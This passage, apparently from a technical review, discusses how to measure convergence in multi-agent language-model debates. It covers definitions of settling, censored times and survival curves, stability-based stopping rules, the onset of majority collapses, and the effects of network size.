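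The benchmark should be applied separately to easy and hard questions. A group may gain accuracy on questions where most agents start with the right answer and lose accuracy on those where only one does, and an average over all questions would hide both effects.

When a group loses its diversity, users no longer see the disagreement that would warn them of a possible mistake, even if the group stays as accurate. Its mistakes also become harder to correct. Shu replaced a ballot with one based on verification, which corrected verdicts before the discussion but had no effect afterwards. A single vote switching can change the verdict of a divided panel but not of a unanimous one. A system can keep the warning by saving the round-0 answers and reporting their split next to the final verdict.

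On opinion questions, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* compares committees of related models with committees from different families, and checks whether each member's final position differs from the one it held before the first turn. Diversity on these questions can fall because members found a reasonable compromise or because one view displaced the others, so the researcher has to read the arguments as well as count the positions. For creative tasks, where the user asked for variety, a fall in diversity across repeated runs is a loss even if each text improves.

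## How long does a group take to settle on an answer?

How quickly a group loses its diversity determines how many rounds of discussion are worth running. It might also reflect how easy the question was or how readily the agents conformed. Researchers use at least four definitions of when a group has settled, and these can give different times for the same discussion.

### Four definitions

Three of the definitions apply to a single discussion. On the two worked questions they give these rounds:

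| Definition | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| First round in which all agents agree | 3 | 2 |
| First round from which the majority stays the same | 1 | 1 |
| Last round in which any agent changes its answer | 3 | 2 |

Most often, a group counts as settled once all agents agree. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), for example, counts the steps until all agents in a network hold the same opinion. Here unanimity comes in the same round as the last change, but a group can also agree in round 1 and split again in round 2. Many protocols end the discussion as soon as all agents agree, so their records can't show a later split.

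An experimenter can identify a settled majority only in retrospect, because one more round might have changed it. The result also depends on the rule for breaking ties, which can change the majority when only one agent changes its answer.

The fourth definition, statistical stability, applies to a whole set of questions. The experimenter counts the agents with the right answer on each question and stops when the distribution of these counts no longer changes much between rounds. The counts for individual questions can still change. In round 0, three agents were right on the first worked question and two on the second. In round 1, two were right on the first and three on the second, so the distribution was the same even though both majorities had reversed.

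### Discussions that stop too early

If the experimenter had stopped both discussions after round 2, the first question would have no unanimity time. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning we know only that the time is longer than two rounds. Averaging only the finished discussion, or recording the unfinished one as 2, would give 2 rounds instead of the true average of 2.5.

A survival curve avoids this by tracking the share of discussions that are still split after each round. Let $n_s$ be the number of discussions still split and still running when round $s$ begins, and $d_s$ the number that become unanimous in that round. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still split after round $t$ is

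$$S(t) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_s}{n_s}\right).$$

In an invented example, ten discussions start out split, and one of them breaks off after round 2 because the experimenter's budget runs out.

| Round | Split and running at the start | Become unanimous | Estimated share still split afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 15% |

The eight discussions that became unanimous took 1.6 rounds on average. According to the curve, all discussions need round 1, 60% need round 2 and 30% need round 3, so a system with a limit of three rounds would run 1.9 rounds on average. The calculation includes the broken-off discussion only for the two rounds it lasted.

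The estimate assumes that discussions break off for reasons unrelated to how close they are to agreement. A token limit probably violates this assumption, since agents that disagree tend to write more. The curve also can't show what would happen after the last round. If it levels off at 15%, the remaining 15% of groups may never agree, in which case the mean time to unanimity doesn't exist. The median still exists as long as more than half of the groups converge.

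Liu and colleagues limit debates about moral dilemmas to five turns and measure efficiency as the average number of turns in debates that reach consensus. Because this average leaves out debates that never reach consensus, it can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose one pair of personas has 100 debates, of which 50 end in agreement at turn 2 and the rest never do. Another pair also has 100 debates, of which 50 end in agreement at turn 2 and 40 at turn 5. The averages are 2 and 3.3 turns, so the first pair looks more efficient, although the second pair agreed just as often by turn 2 and far more often by turn 5. In Liu and colleagues' results, authoritarian personas had both longer debates and fewer agreements, so this bias would understate their disadvantage.

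An average time to consensus leaves out groups that never converge, which matters most when few groups do. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that 165 of 2,160 games among 36 agents (7.6%) ended in consensus, so an average time would describe only those games. For the others, the paper analyses the largest group of agents that agreed, which is a useful second measure.

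### Stopping when the distribution is stable

Hu and colleagues use a four-step procedure based on statistical stability to decide when a panel of judges should stop discussing. The panel consists of seven copies of a model, sampled at temperature 1, that judge questions such as which of two responses is better.

1. After each round, count how many of the seven judgements are right on each question.
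2. Fit a model to these counts. Each question has a hidden probability $\psi$ that a judge gets it right, and each judge then succeeds or fails with that probability. The values of $\psi$ across questions follow a mixture of two Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. An iterative algorithm finds the mixture that makes the observed counts most likely.
3. Compare the fitted mixture with the one from the previous round.
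4. Stop when the difference has been below 0.05 in two consecutive rounds, or after ten rounds.

A mixture of two curves suits the data because the panels soon divide into two kinds. By round 2, most had either no right judge or seven. For the comparison, Hu and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D_t = \max_{\psi}\left|F^t(\psi) - F^{t-1}(\psi)\right|,$$

where $F^t(\psi)$ is the share of questions whose hidden probability is at most $\psi$ in round $t$. If the share of questions with a probability of at most one half goes from 40% to 43%, the gap at that point is 0.03. The statistic is the largest such gap. It often serves as a significance test, but here 0.05 is a distance between curves and not a p-value.

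Requiring two small differences in a row keeps the discussion from stopping during a temporary lull. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on JudgeAnything, a set of questions about images, the statistic fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again, and stayed low only from round 6, so the discussion ran until round 8. A lower threshold also makes the discussion run longer. On JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two responses, discussions with the same model stopped after four rounds at a threshold of 0.20, six at 0.05 and eight at 0.02. At 0.01 they did not stop within the ten rounds.

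Hu and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and question set. The stopping rule ended the discussion after 5.1 of the ten rounds on average, with a range of two to eight. Accuracy was 0.34 points lower on average than after all ten rounds, and 1.03 points lower in the worst case. Each loss is small compared with the standard errors of two to eight points. But stopping early lowered accuracy in 18 combinations, left it unchanged in four and raised it in none, so the later rounds probably helped slightly.

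Hu and colleagues also compared the rule with a fixed three rounds for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe the rule as using fewer rounds on average, but in their results it used four to eight, and its accuracy was 0.03 to 0.61 points higher than with three rounds. The rule uses about two and a half more rounds than a fixed three, though still only half as many as a fixed ten.

The real savings compared with ten rounds are probably below half as well, because Hu and colleagues' debate procedure already ends a discussion once all judges agree, even without the stability rule.

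A distribution can also stabilize at a lower accuracy than the first vote. On a set of sports questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with a majority vote and 74.0% after a full discussion. The stability rule stopped the discussion after seven rounds, when accuracy was 73.7%.

Hu and colleagues' rule depends on counting right judgements, so it can't be applied to questions whose answers are unknown, which are the ones that need judges. It also gives one stopping round for a whole question set, so a user can't use it to check whether a particular panel has finished. It can still help an experimenter use labelled questions to choose a fixed number of rounds for unlabelled ones. Counting the judges who give the most common answer, or tracking the entropy of the answers, would avoid the need for labels, but either measure would miss a group that moves from one unanimous answer to another.

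### When collapses begin

The number of rounds matters most if groups lose correct answers at a particular time. Li and colleagues define the onset as the first round in which a correct majority becomes wrong. They report it for the 253 collapses, the cases in which the first majority was correct but the group ended with a wrong answer.

| Model | Collapses | Onset in round 1 | Onset in round 2 | Onset in round 3 |
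|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 43 | 21 | 22 |
| Phi-4-mini | 112 | 67 | 17 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 35 | 9 | 6 |
| Three other models | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 253 | 149 | 47 | 57 |

Round 1 accounts for 59% of the onsets, ranging from half for Llama-3.1-8B to 70% for Qwen3-4B. In a separate set of four-round debates, 40 of 75 collapses began in round 1.

Surprisingly, more collapses began in round 3 than in round 2. Li and colleagues explain that a group can keep a correct majority or stay divided through round 2 and still end up wrong. Stopping after round 3 may also add to the count. A majority that turned wrong in round 2 could recover in round 3 and not count as a collapse, but one that turned wrong in round 3 had no further round in which to recover. Some of the 57 may therefore be temporary changes that a fourth round would have reversed. In the Mistral Small 4 run on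 MMLU-Pro, however, a fourth round raised the number of collapses from four to seven.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents' behaviour in round 1 predicts a collapse. They scored predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen debate that collapses gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen debate that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from information available before the discussion scored 0.669, and adding behaviour in round 1 raised this to 0.768 (95% interval for the gain 0.080 to 0.118). Adding rounds 2 and 3 raised it to 0.846.

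Some of this improvement comes from detecting collapses rather than forecasting them. By the end of round 1, 149 of the 253 collapses had already begun, so a predictor whose input includes the change in majority detects a collapse that has already started. This applies even more to information from round 3, which decides whether a debate counts as a collapse.

Collapses are also rare, which limits how useful a score with an AUC of 0.768 can be. Such a score could typically catch about 70% of collapses while wrongly flagging 30% of the other debates. Among the 6,925 debates, it would correctly flag about 177 collapses and wrongly flag about 2,000 other debates.

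Disagreement in round 0 is a simpler and even earlier signal. In nine runs of 200 questions each, it predicted with an AUC of 0.878 which correct majorities would collapse. The runs contain few collapses, and the figure can't be compared with 0.768 because the debates differ. With three agents, disagreement is predictive partly because a two-to-one majority collapses if just one of its agents switches.

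Early disagreement precedes corrections as well as collapses, however, which is why Li and colleagues' rules for stopping debates early gained little or nothing.

### Larger groups and sparser networks

In most discussions every agent reads every other agent. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven copies of a model judge 448 news claims true or false over at most ten rounds, and varied how many of the others each agent read (its neighbours) from two to six. In one condition agents responded only to their neighbours' text. In others a formula combined the answers, weighting the agent's own answer and its neighbours' answers separately. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

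| Neighbours each agent reads | Rounds to unanimity, text only | Accuracy, text only | Rounds to unanimity, all weight on own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 71% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 73% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 74% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 76% | 2.9 |

Groups settled in about a quarter less time when each agent read all the others instead of two neighbours, and results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 were similar. Han and colleagues warn that dense networks raise the risk of confident agreement on a wrong answer, but average accuracy rose slightly with the number of neighbours.

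Times were shortest in the last column, where agents put all the weight on their own answers. This is hard to explain, because such agents should keep their answers, and a split group should stay split however many neighbours each agent has. Han and colleagues leave the time undefined when a group doesn't agree within ten rounds. If the averages omit those groups, a setting in which few groups converge can look fast. That would not explain why the times fall as neighbours are added, so the neighbours may also have influenced the agents in ways the formula doesn't include.

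Seven agents that all read one another took about five rounds to settle on an answer here, while 95% of Shu's seven-judge panels were unanimous after one round. Both groups had seven members and two possible answers, so the prompts, models and questions can matter more than group size.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) measures how long disagreement takes to halve, which can be calculated even for groups that never agree completely. Disagreement between agents on random networks fell exponentially over rounds, and it fell faster when the network had more connections. For comparison, five agents that copied one another at random would halve their disagreement in about three rounds.

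Much larger groups have been studied only in simulations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. In each meeting, two agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. To avoid millions of calls to a model, each agent draws its word from probabilities that an earlier study extracted from one of four models. A round has as many meetings as there are agents, and a population has converged when more than 98% of recent meetings end in a match.

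For three of the four models, populations converged fastest when any two agents could meet and slowest when each agent had four fixed neighbours. QwQ-32B populations took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long with four neighbours as when any two agents could meet, depending on the pair of words, and at most 1.8 times as long with 16 neighbours. Llama 3.1 70B did not follow this order for most word pairs.

Population size had a smaller effect in the one case with published medians. For the words "young" and "old", Llama populations with four neighbours per agent took a median of 64 rounds to converge with 1,000 agents and 79 with 100,000. On a slightly less regular network, the median rose from 108 to 267. When any two agents could meet, none of these populations converged within the 100,000-round limit.

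The censoring problem also occurs with another pair, "more" and "less". On the four-neighbour network with 1,000 agents, the median time was 508 rounds, but only 10% of runs converged. These agents have no question to answer and no reasons to exchange, so their times are weak evidence of how long a large group would need to discuss an exam question.

### Does fast convergence mean that the question was easy?

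Fast convergence can reflect an easy question, conformity or both. Agents that agree in round 0 can't have influenced one another, so their agreement means that the model answers the question consistently, though not necessarily correctly.

How quickly a group agrees depends partly on how ready its agents are to change their answers. Du and colleagues got longer discussions of the same problems by prompting agents to hold on to their own solutions, and Han and colleagues' agents settled the same claims sooner when they read responses from more neighbours. The time also depends on the model as well as the question. On JudgeAnything, Hu and colleagues' rule stopped two models after two rounds and a third after eight.

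A re-ask control can separate the two causes. The experimenter draws one survival curve for the discussing group and one for the re-asked agents. If both curves fall equally fast, the agents would have converged without a discussion, but if the discussing group converges sooner, the peers' messages caused the difference. Li and colleagues' re-asked agents stayed split more often than those that read one another.

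How quickly a panel agrees is a weak guide to whether its verdict is correct. Shu's panels agreed immediately on 115 of 291 programs, and eight of those verdicts (7.0%) were wrong. Assuming the panels that agreed immediately kept their verdicts, those that began with a disagreement ended up wrong on 14 of 176 programs (8.0%).
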